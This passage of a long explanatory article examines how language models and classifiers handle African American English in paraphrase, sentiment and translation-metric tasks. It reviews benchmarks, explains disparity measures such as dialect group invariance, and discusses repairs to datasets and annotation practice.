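| Both in SAE | How do I remember these names? | How can I remember these names? | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| One rewritten | How do I rememba dese names? | How can I remember these names? | 3/9 = 0.33 |
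| Both rewritten alike | How do I rememba dese names? | How can I rememba dese names? | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Both rewritten differently | How do I rememba dese names? | How can I rememba dem names? | 4/8 = 0.50 |

Rewriting one question in a pair cuts the overlap between the two by more than half. If both questions change in the same way, the overlap stays the same, and a model that relies on it has no extra difficulty. The program chooses randomly between spellings such as "dese" and "dem", which makes some of these pairs harder, though still easier than when only one question changes.

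Ziems and colleagues do not say whether they changed one or both texts in each pair. Their counts cover only changes to the "primary sentence or question". Two more datasets from the same Hugging Face user offer a clue. In *VALUE mnli negative concord*, which contains pairs from an inference test, one pair has "it didn't do me no good" in both texts, while many others have only one changed text. In *MULTI VALUE stsb finna future*, which contains pairs from STS-B, both sentences in one pair mention an academy that "finna get its own internal report next week".

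The rules therefore seem to change each text separately, wherever it contains a suitable construction. If the same is true of QQP, the rules changed both questions in many pairs and only one in others. This is an inference from uploaded copies of other tests, so it isn't certain.

If this is right, VALUE provides little evidence about the case that probably matters most in practice. When an AAE speaker searches a website for an existing answer, the site will mostly compare their question with questions in standard English. This corresponds to the "one rewritten" row of the table, where RoBERTa's accuracy could be well below 89.5%.

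### Which features change a model's answer

Ziems and colleagues did test changes to only one text of each pair in MNLI, another part of GLUE. In MNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). This inference task is closely related to paraphrase, since two sentences that mean the same thing follow from each other. The researchers took pairs that RoBERTa had classified correctly, added one AAE feature to the second sentence, and counted the answers that became wrong.

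| Feature added | Pairs | New errors | Most common new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 625 | 6.9% | Neutral taken for contradiction |
| AAE words and spellings | 4,902 | 5.9% | Entailment taken for neutral |
| Dropped "who" or "that" | 324 | 5.9% | Entailment taken for neutral |
| Dropped auxiliary | 1,477 | 4.2% | Neutral taken for contradiction |
| "Been" or "done" | 457 | 3.1% | Neutral taken for contradiction |
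| Uninflected verb | 1,526 | 2.9% | Entailment taken for neutral |

Negative inversion had the highest rate, 9.1%, but that was one error in 11 pairs.

The three features that mostly caused missed entailments support the overlap explanation. RoBERTa had correctly labelled the pairs as entailments until some words changed form. Ziems and colleagues suggest that it had relied on shared words and phrases, at least for the word swaps and the uninflected verbs. Negative concord causes a different error. When the program changed "not see a resemblance" to "not see no resemblance" in the second sentence of one pair, RoBERTa labelled the pair a contradiction. It seems to have treated the extra negative word as evidence of disagreement.

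A few of these errors come from flaws in the program. For example, it changed "It was the right church" to "It was the rite church", and a reader could reasonably take "rite" to mean a ceremony.

These counts also suggest that overall accuracy understates how many answers change. The word swaps alone produced about 290 new errors, or 3% of the 9,682 pairs in the test, yet RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell by only 0.8 points with all the changes combined. Many other answers must have changed from wrong to right, unless the two tests differ in some other way. On QQP, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points, a similar number of answers may have changed in both directions.

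### High similarity scores

A more recent result seems to show that models recognise AAE and SAE versions of a text as equivalent. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and y:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the two embeddings. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

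Yang applied this measure with EmbeddingGemma, a small Google model designed for the purpose. One set of texts contained Groenwold and colleagues' AAE tweets and human translations of them into SAE. For comparison, Yang also damaged the SAE texts or translated them into other languages.

| Compared with the SAE version of a tweet | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Characters swapped (5% rate) | 0.956 |
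| Characters inserted (5% rate) | 0.951 |
| The AAE tweet | 0.92 |
| Characters deleted (15% rate) | 0.840 |
| Capitals changed | 0.702 to 0.786 |
| Translated into one of six languages | 0.534 to 0.872 |
| Unrelated text | 0.41 |

The other set came from *Multi-VALUE* (2022), a successor to VALUE that covers more varieties and also uses rules meant to preserve meaning. The average similarity between SAE texts and their rule-generated versions was above 0.98 for AAE and for each of four other varieties. These scores are probably higher than those for the tweets because the rules leave most words unchanged, whereas human translators reword more freely.

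Yang's test shows that the embedding model can tell a dialect version of a text from an unrelated text. Paraphrase classification is harder because many non-paraphrase pairs are about the same subject. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" would probably also score far above 0.41. The test includes no such pairs, so it can't show whether dialect paraphrases score higher than these pairs.

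A developer who uses similarity scores to detect paraphrases has to choose a threshold and count every pair above it as a paraphrase. Suppose SAE paraphrases typically score 0.97, near misses in SAE score 0.94, and paraphrases between AAE and SAE score 0.92. A threshold of 0.95 separates the first two groups well but rejects the typical AAE paraphrase. Lowering it to 0.91 would let in the AAE paraphrases, but also the near misses. These numbers are invented, except for the 0.92, but they illustrate how a classifier can get most dialect pairs wrong even when their average similarity is high.

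High similarity doesn't guarantee that two texts mean the same thing. The uploaded STS-B data include the sentence "In a few billion years, the Milky Way and Andromeda finna collide," in which a rule replaced "will" with "finna". "Finna" means "about to", so the new sentence contradicts itself. An embedding model could easily give the two versions a score close to 1 because only one word has changed.

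Search programs often use embeddings to find relevant texts, so poor matching could affect them too. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested AI agents that find and act on emails. The agents did worse on all three benchmarks when the requests were worded in various English dialects. This was a deliberate worst case, because the requests contained as many dialect features as possible. They did worse on dialect requests even when they had found the right email, so failed matching can't be the only cause.

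### Metrics that confuse dialect with meaning

Developers of translation programs use automatic metrics to score a translation, usually by comparing it with one written by a person. These metrics do much the same job as a paraphrase model, since they have to recognise the same meaning in different words. In 2023, Jiao Sun and colleagues (not the team that built the slang benchmark) proposed a way to test them on dialect. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, explain the idea. The tester compares a sentence with two others: a version in another dialect, and a version in the same dialect with a changed meaning. A metric fails if

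similarity to the version with a changed meaning ≥ similarity to the version in another dialect

Sun's team found that existing metrics were not robust to dialect by this standard. A program that wrote correctly in the "wrong" dialect could therefore score lower than one that made a mistake in the expected dialect. Joshi and colleagues give the same warning about text generation in general. Sun's test is stricter than Yang's because the comparison text is a near miss rather than unrelated.

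Aepli and colleagues built a similar test for Swiss German, which has no standard spelling. They took machine translations that native speakers had rated as perfect, paired translations of the same sentence that were spelled differently, and changed the meaning of one by hand.

| Sentence | Meaning | Overlap with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde. | They were treated for injuries. | – |
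| Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde. | They were treated for injuries. | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde. | They were punished because of injuries. | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Metrics based on overlap score the wrong sentence higher, as with "He been ate". Aepli and colleagues tested neural metrics and metrics that count matching words or letters, and concluded that none could reliably evaluate Swiss German, especially one sentence at a time. Swiss German is very different from AAE, but writers of both spell the same word in several ways. VALUE's list includes "prob", "probly" and "prolly" for "probably". A metric that treats each spelling as a different word would have the same problem with AAE.

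### Slang and idioms

Slang and idioms can mislead a model even when the rest of the sentence is in standard English. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, give the example "Her swan song disappointed her fans." A swan song is a final performance, so "Her final performance disappointed her fans" is a paraphrase and "Her bird song disappointed her fans" is not. Word overlap with the original is 3/7, or 0.43, for the paraphrase and 4/6, or 0.67, for the non-paraphrase.

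Jin and colleagues built two sets of slang paraphrase pairs. Their study covered five OpenAI models, from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4, and they report scores of 86.8 and 77.7 on the slang sets without extra help. GPT-4 scored 78.3 on PAWS, which contains word-swapped pairs in standard English, so the slang pairs were not clearly harder. But the slang sets and PAWS differ in content, so the scores don't measure how much difficulty the slang adds. Measuring that would require the same pairs with the slang replaced by plain English. The slang sets also seem to include ordinary idioms such as "swan song", and GPT-4 helped write one of the sets.

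The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models do better with a diagram of each sentence's meaning, which shows who did what to whom. Adding the diagrams lowered the two slang scores by 6.6 and 8.8 points and the PAWS score by 3.0 points. The diagrams don't help when they represent an idiom literally. In the swan song example, the diagram shows the phrase as a song connected with a swan, which makes the sentence look more like the one about bird song.

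### Rewriting AAE in standard English

To rewrite a text in another dialect, a model must produce a paraphrase rather than recognise one. In 2023, Deas and colleagues tested language models on this task and found that they misinterpreted some features of AAE. Such errors can produce fluent SAE with the wrong meaning, for example "She has been married" for "She BEEN married".

These errors could spread if developers use a model's rewrites as training data. If a sentence and its faulty rewrite are labelled as a match, a paraphrase classifier trained on them would learn the misreading as correct. But a model that rewrites a sentence badly might still classify it well, because picking the right meaning from two sentences is easier than producing it. Similarly, the models in the Australian and Indian slang test did far better when choosing from four options than when filling in a blank.

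## How the disparity is measured

Researchers measure dialect disparities in two main ways. A group comparison sorts real-world texts by language variety and compares a classifier's error rates across the groups. A pair comparison gives the classifier the same text in two varieties and checks whether its output changes. Group comparisons come closer to what speakers experience, while pair comparisons are better at isolating dialect as the cause.

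### Error rates in two groups of texts

Suppose annotators who know each variety pick out 200 neutral posts in SAE and 200 in AAE, and a sentiment classifier wrongly labels some of them negative.

| Variety | Neutral posts | Labelled negative | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| AAE | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The rate for AAE is 2.5 times the rate for SAE, and the gap is 18 percentage points. Another sample of posts would give slightly different figures. A 95% confidence interval allows for this:

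gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts. The interval for the gap is 18 ± 7.8 points, or about 10 to 26 points. A similar calculation for the ratio gives an interval of about 1.6 to 3.8. With the same two error rates but only 50 posts per group, the interval for the gap would be about 2 to 34 points.

The interval accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if the annotators had misread the AAE or if many of the posts were in the wrong group.

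### Sorting texts into varieties

The simplest way to sort posts is by the demographic make-up of the neighbourhood where the author posted. Blodgett and colleagues caution that this is only a rough guide to an author's likely background. The method covers only people who share their location, and it doesn't show whether a particular post contains any AAE.

A dialect classifier infers dialect from the words in a text. To build the public TwitterAAE corpus, Blodgett and colleagues kept all the tweets of any user whose language their model rated at least 80% African American-aligned and less than 5% Hispanic- or Asian-aligned. This produced 830,000 tweets, plus 7.3 million from a corresponding set of white-aligned users. Because they selected users rather than tweets, the corpus can include tweets written entirely in SAE, and it leaves out people who use AAE only occasionally. Researchers can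 instead apply a cut-off to each tweet, but that favours tweets with the most distinctive vocabulary.

A density score counts specific features, so anyone can see why a text scored high. Its accuracy depends on the detectors for those features. Dorn and colleagues detect the dropped copula by looking for a pronoun followed by a noun, as in "She a nurse", so they would probably miss "He nice". They also point out that other groups, such as queer communities, have adopted some AAE features.

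Self-report avoids guessing, but people usually report their race, which is only a proxy for dialect. In the survey used to recruit annotators for *Multi-VALUE*, people say which dialect they speak and then judge whether sentences from linguistics journals are grammatical in it. After about nine questions, the researchers can check whether the answers fit the dialect. The same survey could also confirm the dialect of people who contribute texts.

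Sorting errors usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose that only 40% of the "AAE" group in the example is really AAE, and that the classifier treats the rest as it treats SAE. The group's error rate is then

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 12% = 19.2%

The sorting errors shrink the measured gap from 18 points to about 7. With 200 posts in each group, the confidence interval for the measured gap runs from about 0 to 14, so a study could easily miss the true disparity. If a study with the same sorting errors measured a gap of 18 points, the true gap would be 45.

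A share of 40% is realistic for web pages, since AAE speakers found AAE features in fewer than half of the C4 texts they checked. The assumption that a classifier makes errors on the other 60% at the same rate as on ordinary SAE is less certain. If those texts are lists of search terms or song titles, the classifier may make more or fewer errors on them, so the gap could be larger or smaller.

### Topic and swearing

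Two groups of texts can differ in more than dialect. The table splits the posts from the example by whether they contain swearing.

| Posts labelled negative | With swearing | Without swearing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 5 of 10 (50%) | 19 of 190 (10%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| AAE | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The overall rates are still 12% and 30%, but the classifier treats the two varieties identically after accounting for swearing. The whole gap comes from the larger share of AAE posts with swearing. A similar effect could contribute to Dorn and colleagues' results, because their density score counts swear words. Topic can also produce a gap. If one group has more posts about breakups and the other has more about holidays, a classifier that rates posts on sad subjects too negatively will make more errors on the first group.

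Researchers can compare posts with similar topics and amounts of swearing, but this can hide part of the problem. In "a good ass movie", the word "ass" is part of the dialect, so a study that leaves out such sentences, or controls for the word, excludes an error that AAE speakers face. A report should give both the overall gap, which measures how much worse the classifier works for these speakers, and the gap among similar posts, which helps explain why.

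### Two versions of the same text

A paired comparison keeps the topic constant because each text serves as its own control. Suppose 200 neutral posts exist in both SAE and AAE, and a classifier makes as many errors on each version as in the first example.

| | SAE version right | SAE version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAE version right | 130 | 10 |
| AAE version wrong | 46 | 14 |

The gap is again 18 points, (46 − 10)/200, with a slightly narrower interval of about 11 to 25 points. Only the 56 posts where the classifier got one version right and the other wrong contribute to the gap. McNemar's test, a standard check, measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a split at least as uneven as 46 to 10.

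Some paired tests of sentiment systems vary the person mentioned rather than the dialect. For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built 8,640 such sentences from eleven templates. To test for racial bias, they compared sentences such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" with the same sentences containing names more common among white Americans, such as Amanda. Most of the 219 systems they tested, which came from a public contest, gave slightly but consistently higher scores to sentences about one race or one gender.

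Every sentence in that test is in standard English, so it measures how a system's scores change with the person a text mentions, not with the variety its author writes in. A word list with no scores for the names would pass perfectly but could still score "It ain't never good" as positive. Kiritchenko and Mohammad state that they did not examine accuracy on text by different groups, so their results are not evidence for or against dialect bias.

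### Pairs made by rules

Pair comparisons need a second version of each text, written by a person or a program. *Multi-VALUE* generates this version using rules for 189 grammatical features, and covers 50 varieties of English. The rules come from an atlas in which linguists recorded how common each feature is in each variety. The program always applies a feature that the atlas lists as obligatory, but applies a rare one 30% of the time. Because the researchers control every change, they can test one feature at a time.

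Speakers checked the rules on about 19,000 sentence pairs. Each of the 92 rules with enough examples was right more than 81% of the time, and 55 were always right. Whole sentences did worse, with speakers fully accepting 82.7% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English and only 66.1% of those in Indian English, which has more features per sentence. Small error rates add up, so if each change has a 95% chance of being right, a sentence with eight changes has only a 66% chance of having no mistakes.

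The check is also weakest for AAE, because only one of the 72 participants spoke urban African American English, while 29 spoke Chicano English. In VALUE, the earlier version, three AAE speakers judged each sentence, so its AAE rules have better support.

### Pairs made by language models

A language model can change vocabulary and tone as well as grammar. *AAVENUE* (Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o-mini to translate 1,000 examples from each of five tasks into AAE. The examples included film review sentences from SST-2. Ten AAE speakers from New York rated how well the translations reflected AAE, and their average ratings for the five tasks were between 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10. The table gives the sentiment results, with the last two columns calculated from the published accuracy and error-overlap figures.

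| Model | Accuracy on SAE | Accuracy on AAE | Wrong only in AAE | Wrong only in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.4% | 88.4% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.0% | 92.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 87.3% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7% | 87.1% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0% | 91.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Every model did slightly worse on AAE. For the three OpenAI models, the last two columns differ by more than chance would usually produce, but the Gemini drops of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

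Gupta and colleagues seem to misread their own table when they conclude, from an overlap of only 5% to 10% on SST-2, that errors in the two dialects barely overlap. In all 25 combinations of model and task, the overlap figure is lower than both error rates and follows them closely, as it would if it were the share of all texts that a model got wrong in both versions. On this reading, GPT-4o-mini got 9.6% of the SAE sentences wrong and 8.4% wrong in both dialects, so nearly nine in ten of its SAE errors recurred in AAE, and most of its mistakes came from sentences that are hard in either dialect.

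In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate twelve tasks into AAE and four other varieties. They discarded translations that stayed too close to the original, so the test measures performance on heavily rewritten text. Speakers of each variety rated the translations at least 6.02 out of 7 on average. On SST-2, the direction of the gap depended on the prompt. DeepSeek-v3 scored higher on AAE than on SAE when it answered directly (91.9% against 90.0%) but slightly lower when it reasoned step by step (92.3% against 93.1%).

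In *EnDive*, the same model's accuracy on a pronoun task fell from 82% in SAE to 55% in AAE, while no model in *AAVENUE* lost more than 3.3 points on that task. The two papers tested different models, but such a large difference raises the question of whether every translation in *EnDive* kept the information needed to answer.

Model-made pairs have a more general weakness, because the AAE a model writes may differ from the AAE people write. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* cites earlier research which found that models' attempts at AAE are often ungrammatical and reinforce stereotypes. Using the same model in more than one role also risks circularity. In *AAVENUE*, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the AAE and took the test, and in *EnDive*, GPT-4o also graded the fluency of its own translations.

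### Pairs written by speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, creating a dataset called ReDial. Speakers checked each other's work for naturalness, and other people checked that no number or condition was missing. With a direct prompt, the models solved an average of 59.7% of the problems in standard English and 52.9% in AAE.

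Lin and colleagues then used rules like VALUE's to make AAE versions of the same problems. Scores generally fell as they added more AAE features, but even the versions with the most features lowered scores less than the speakers' AAE did. They also added typing errors to the standard English until the models predicted it as poorly as the AAE, but the larger models still did worse on the AAE.

Rule-made tests may therefore underestimate the disparity, partly because speakers change whole phrases. For example, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which no grammar rule would produce. But "wrap it up" is less precise in any variety, so part of the drop may come from looser wording rather than dialect. Nobody rewrote the problems as freely in standard English for comparison.

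ReDial contains no sentiment or paraphrase task. To apply its method to sentiment, dialect speakers would have to rewrite labelled reviews and confirm that each version expresses the same feeling as the original.

### Scores that depend on how the dialect was made

Rule-made text causes a different problem when researchers use the same rules to train a model and to test it. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured the effect for five regional dialects of Korean. Rules inserted dialect words and endings into standard Korean, and Han trained a language model on the result. Another copy of the model learned from real dialect text. Han then calculated how much of the benefit of real data the artificial data provided:

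recovery = (score with artificial data − score without training) / (score with real data − score without training)

One score used a list of dialect markers to check whether the model's output matched the requested region. The rules that generated the artificial data could produce every marker on this list, and the best model trained on that data reached 119%, where 100% would mean artificial dialect did as well as real dialect. When Han instead compared the output with sentences by real speakers, recovery was 72%.

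To test this explanation, Han withheld a fifth of the dialect markers from the rules, trained a new model and scored it only on the withheld markers. Recovery, measured by counting those markers in the output, was 8.1%, compared with 91.8% for a model of the same training size whose rules had included them. Three measures that don't use the marker list, including one of comprehension, did not fall. The model had learned the particular forms that the rules produced, so a high marker count did not show a general command of the dialect.

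The main comparison uses one training run per condition, and the two training sets shared only about two thirds of their source sentences. However, another model, trained on a different sample of artificial text made without the same markers, gave almost the same result (8.4%), and the 84-point drop is far larger than the differences between repeated runs.

Han's scores concern text that models write, so the size of the effect may not carry over to classifiers. But English research has the same overlap between training and test data. Ziems and colleagues used VALUE's rules to produce the African American English on which they both trained and tested RoBERTa, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the rules. Testing such a model on sentences that speakers wrote themselves would avoid this problem.

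### Dialect group invariance

Many paired tests have no reference labels, so they can only measure how often a model's answer stays the same. Hassan and colleagues introduced a score for this, dialect group invariance (DGI):

DGI = pairs with the same label for both versions / all pairs

In one test, four models labelled the sentiment of 5,000 tweets in African American English and of their translations into Standard American English. DGI, the share of tweets whose label stayed the same after translation, was 0.79 for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, 0.78 for Phi-3 and 0.72 for Claude 3 Haiku. The models therefore changed their label for 21% to 28% of the tweets.

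Some of those changes may come from the translation, since GPT-4o-mini sometimes softened a tweet's wording. Hassan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini translate the SAE back into AAE, to assess how the model represents AAE. Two-way DGI, the share of tweets whose original, SAE and new AAE versions all get the same label, ranged from 0.66 to 0.71.

To reduce the effect of translation errors, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adds conditional DGI, which leaves out tweets whose label differs between the original and the new AAE version, as well as tweets whose new version sounded unnatural to AAE speakers. An invented set of 100 tweets, all with natural-sounding new versions, shows how the three scores differ.

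| Labels | Tweets |
|---|---|
| All three versions agree | 70 |
| Original AAE and SAE agree, new AAE differs | 10 |
| Original AAE and new AAE agree, SAE differs | 12 |
| Original AAE differs from both of the others | 8 |

DGI is (70 + 10)/100, or 0.80, and two-way DGI is 0.70. Conditional DGI uses only the 82 tweets in the first and third rows, so it is 70/82, or 0.85.

### The REAL-AAE audit

The same paper, from July 2026, used all three scores in the largest paired test of sentiment labels on natural AAE so far. Its corpus, REAL-AAE, contains 17,479 TwitterAAE tweets of at least ten words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and back. Starting from real AAE avoids the main weakness of *AAVENUE* and *EnDive*, because any artificial wording is in the SAE versions.

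Three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the sets. The abstract cites "91.3% semantic agreement" as evidence of quality, but according to the detailed results, this figure is how often the three gave the same answer about meaning, not how often they judged a translation faithful.

Six open models labelled every version as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how often their labels changed. Stable tweets are those that meet the requirements for conditional DGI. The last column shows the estimated share of tweets with the same label in both AAE versions. This estimate uses the published scores and is two-way DGI divided by a version of conditional DGI without the naturalness requirement.

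| Model | AAE to SAE, all tweets | AAE to SAE, stable tweets | Between two AAE versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 15% | 13% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 17% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 21% | 19% | 9% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 22% | 21% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 51% | 42% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 48% | 50% |

The label differed between versions for 13% to 48% of stable tweets. Leaving out the unstable tweets lowers the rates of label changes only slightly, so the researchers conclude that translation errors explain only a small part of the changes.

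Based on the last column, the models seem to fall into two groups. Gemma, Phi-4, Mistral and Phi-3 changed their labels two to seven times as often between AAE and SAE as between two AAE versions, which is good evidence that something about the SAE version affects their labels. DeepSeek and Llama changed their labels about equally often in both comparisons, so their high rates may have little to do with dialect.

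Conditional DGI doesn't correct for this kind of instability. A model that ignores the text and picks one of the three labels at random would give both AAE versions the same label a third of the time, so those tweets would count as stable. Its SAE label would still differ on two thirds of them, and its conditional DGI would be 0.33, which would look like severe dialect bias.

### What a changed label can mean

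DGI also doesn't show which label is right. In the paired example above, the classifier got 46 posts wrong only in AAE and 10 wrong only in SAE. If the only labels are "negative" and "not negative", DGI is 144/200, or 0.72. It would be the same if 10 posts were wrong only in AAE and 46 only in SAE, or if the split were 28 to 28. A model that labels every text neutral has a perfect DGI of 1. When researchers use DGI to judge a repair such as activation steering, the repair could therefore raise the score just by making the model's labels less varied.

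REAL-AAE could help settle which labels are right. The annotation form included questions for the three AAE speakers about the sentiment of each original tweet and whether the translation preserved it. The paper reports how often the speakers agreed on whether sentiment was preserved, but it doesn't compare the models' labels with the speakers' own, so it gives no error rate even for these 2,000 tweets.

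Translating back into AAE can also hide a change in meaning. If a translator drops an affectionate "ass" from a tweet and adds one again when asked to write AAE, the two AAE versions match and get the same label. The tweet then counts as stable, although the SAE version is less affectionate. Conditional DGI uses only the speakers' judgements of how natural the new AAE sounds. They also judged whether each SAE version kept the original meaning, and leaving out the tweets whose SAE version did not would be a more direct solution.

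The researchers also ran an ordinary sentiment classifier on the original tweets and their SAE translations. Its labels matched for 81% of the pairs, which they treat as evidence that translation usually preserves sentiment. Gemma's labels matched for 85% of the pairs, but the researchers treat its mismatches as evidence of dialect bias. Without human labels, a mismatch could come from either dialect bias or a change in sentiment during translation.

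The audit also tested whether models favor AAE or SAE continuations of tweets. All six assigned a higher probability to the SAE continuation, even when the tweet began in AAE, and this preference was strongest in sentences with negative concord. These results measure how probable the models rate each continuation, not how they label sentiment. When the models had to choose between the two continuations, the result also depended on where the researchers cut the tweet. Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 40% of the time with the original cuts and 60% of the time with cuts at the midpoint. The researchers attribute this change to missing or repeated words where the two parts meet, and they rely more on the probabilities, which barely changed.

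### A baseline of rewording within SAE

Any rewording can change a model's label, especially when a text is close to the line between neutral and positive. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers need to measure how often labels change when SAE text is reworded in SAE. Suppose two models each label the two texts differently in 20% of AAE–SAE pairs, giving both a DGI of 0.80. If rewording within SAE changes 5% of the first model's labels and 18% of the second's, dialect accounts for up to 15 percentage points of the first model's changes but only about 2 of the second's.

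Neither Hassan and colleagues nor the REAL-AAE audit reports such a baseline. Yang and Lin and colleagues compared AAE with text full of random character changes or typing errors, which partly answers the objection that any altered text would cause trouble. But typing errors mostly preserve word choice and tone, while a translator changes both.

A fair baseline would change the text about as much as the dialect translation does. TwitterAAE's white-aligned tweets would be a good source, since many are as casual as the AAE tweets. The same translator could turn them into tidy SAE, and the change in labels would show how much of the AAE result comes from formal wording and corrected spelling. Researchers should also run each text more than once, because a model can give different answers for the same text. Han couldn't get fully repeatable output even with settings meant to remove randomness,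 and reported the median of three runs.

The baseline has to be in SAE because rewording within AAE can't show whether a model is equally unstable in both varieties. If rewording in SAE also changed half of Llama's labels, the model would be unreliable in both. If it changed only 10%, AAE speakers would be getting much less consistent labels than SAE speakers, and DGI doesn't measure that disparity.

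## Ways to repair the datasets and the models

A developer can correct a classifier's training data, or try to compensate for bad data by changing the model. Most tests of either approach used toxicity labels, so they give only indirect evidence about sentiment and paraphrase.

### Collecting more dialect text

Dropping C4's blocklist would bring back only a little AAE, since Deas and colleagues found that pages flagged as AAE make up 0.11% of C4 without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. The blocklist also removes some text that AAE speakers consider inappropriate, so a developer who drops it needs another way to find such text. A newer filter isn't necessarily better, since most that Deas and colleagues tested gave AAE lower scores. Before using a filter, developers could run it on text from known AAE speakers and measure how much it would delete.

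A larger increase in AAE data has to come from new sources. Deas and colleagues recommend involving AAE speakers in choosing them, especially for models meant for medicine or law, and adding AAE to the benchmarks that guide development. The sources should also cover several registers, the styles people use in different situations, because someone who texts in AAE may write a complaint quite differently. The transcribed conversations in Deas and colleagues' filter test come to about 700,000 words, which is negligible in a pretraining corpus but enough for a sizeable task dataset. For national varieties, BESSTIE used an easier method, taking reviews from selected cities and comments from forums that native speakers chose.

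Deas and colleagues trained no models on the restored text, so they can't say how much it would improve accuracy.

### Recruiting and paying annotators who speak the variety

*We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* argues that the people who write and label a dataset strongly influence what it includes and emphasizes. Recruiting by race alone may not change the labels much, so recruiters can ask about dialect instead. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) asked Black Americans on the recruitment website Prolific to rate how often they use AAE, how well they understand it and how likely they are to say certain example phrases. They recruited 498 AAE speakers for an experiment this way and paid them 15 dollars an hour. People can misjudge their own knowledge, so adding a short grammar test like the one for *Multi-VALUE* would help.

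Annotation on this scale is feasible too. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, collected 8,654 judgements of 1,357 texts from 228 Black Americans familiar with AAE. They paid two and a half times the federal minimum wage, or about 18 dollars an hour. At that rate, collecting three labels for each of 10,000 tweets would cost about 3,000 dollars in wages if each label takes 20 seconds. Screening, training, website fees and breaks for people who read a lot of hostile text would add to this.

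Dataset makers could save money by sending only dialect text to AAE speakers, but they would first have to identify that text. Sandoval and colleagues' annotators rated how much texts contained AAE features on a scale from −2 to 2. They gave the endings of real tweets from an AAE collection −0.57 and interviews with Black Americans only 0.18. The tweet endings may have been too short to contain many features. A program that sorts texts by dialect would probably also send some AAE to the wrong annotators.

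Dorn and colleagues used AAE speakers' labels to test models but not to train one, so their study doesn't show how many of the errors training on such labels would remove.

### Keeping individual labels and adding context

Suppose two annotators who don't speak AAE label an AAE tweet negative, and one who does labels it neutral. A majority vote records only "negative". If the dataset keeps all three labels, a model can learn to give "negative" a probability of two thirds, but it still favors the wrong label if the AAE speaker is right. The individual labels become much more useful if the dataset also records which annotators speak AAE, because developers can then give those annotators' labels more weight.

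Keeping each annotator's labels also helps when speakers of the same variety disagree. The three AAE speakers in Deas and colleagues' study hardly agreed on which texts reinforce stereotypes, and a majority vote would have made disputed labels look like facts. But a model trained on three people's labels may learn their personal habits, so datasets still need more annotators.

Giving annotators context can change their labels. For example, workers who knew a tweet's likely dialect rated it offensive less often. But a classifier may not have the same context. Zhou and colleagues describe a tweet with a link that annotators could see but their models could not. If a label depends on a conversation or an author's profile, the classifier needs that information too, and providing it means collecting more personal data about the people whose texts it classifies.

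### Data statements

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a description of whose language it contains and who labelled it. The table gives five of the fields listed in Wenink's *Data Statements for NLP*, with invented entries for a sentiment dataset.

| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the makers chose and why | Restaurant reviews, to test sentiment models on AAE |
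| Language variety | A standard language tag and a description in words | en-US; AAE as written by adults in Atlanta |
| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social class | 210 writers aged 18 to 70, all AAE speakers |
| Annotator demographic | The same, plus training in linguistics | Nine AAE speakers from Atlanta, two of them linguists |
| Speech situation | Circumstances such as time and place | Written online in 2026 |

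The description in words matters because the tag "en-US" covers both AAE and SAE. But the data statement for *NatCS* (2023), a dataset of customer support conversations, describes the variety only as "EN-US", with no particular sub-type targeted. The speakers and annotators were all proficient in EN-US, and the annotators had formal training in linguistics, but the only demographic detail is that both groups included men and women of various ages. A developer could not tell from the statement whether any of them speak AAE.

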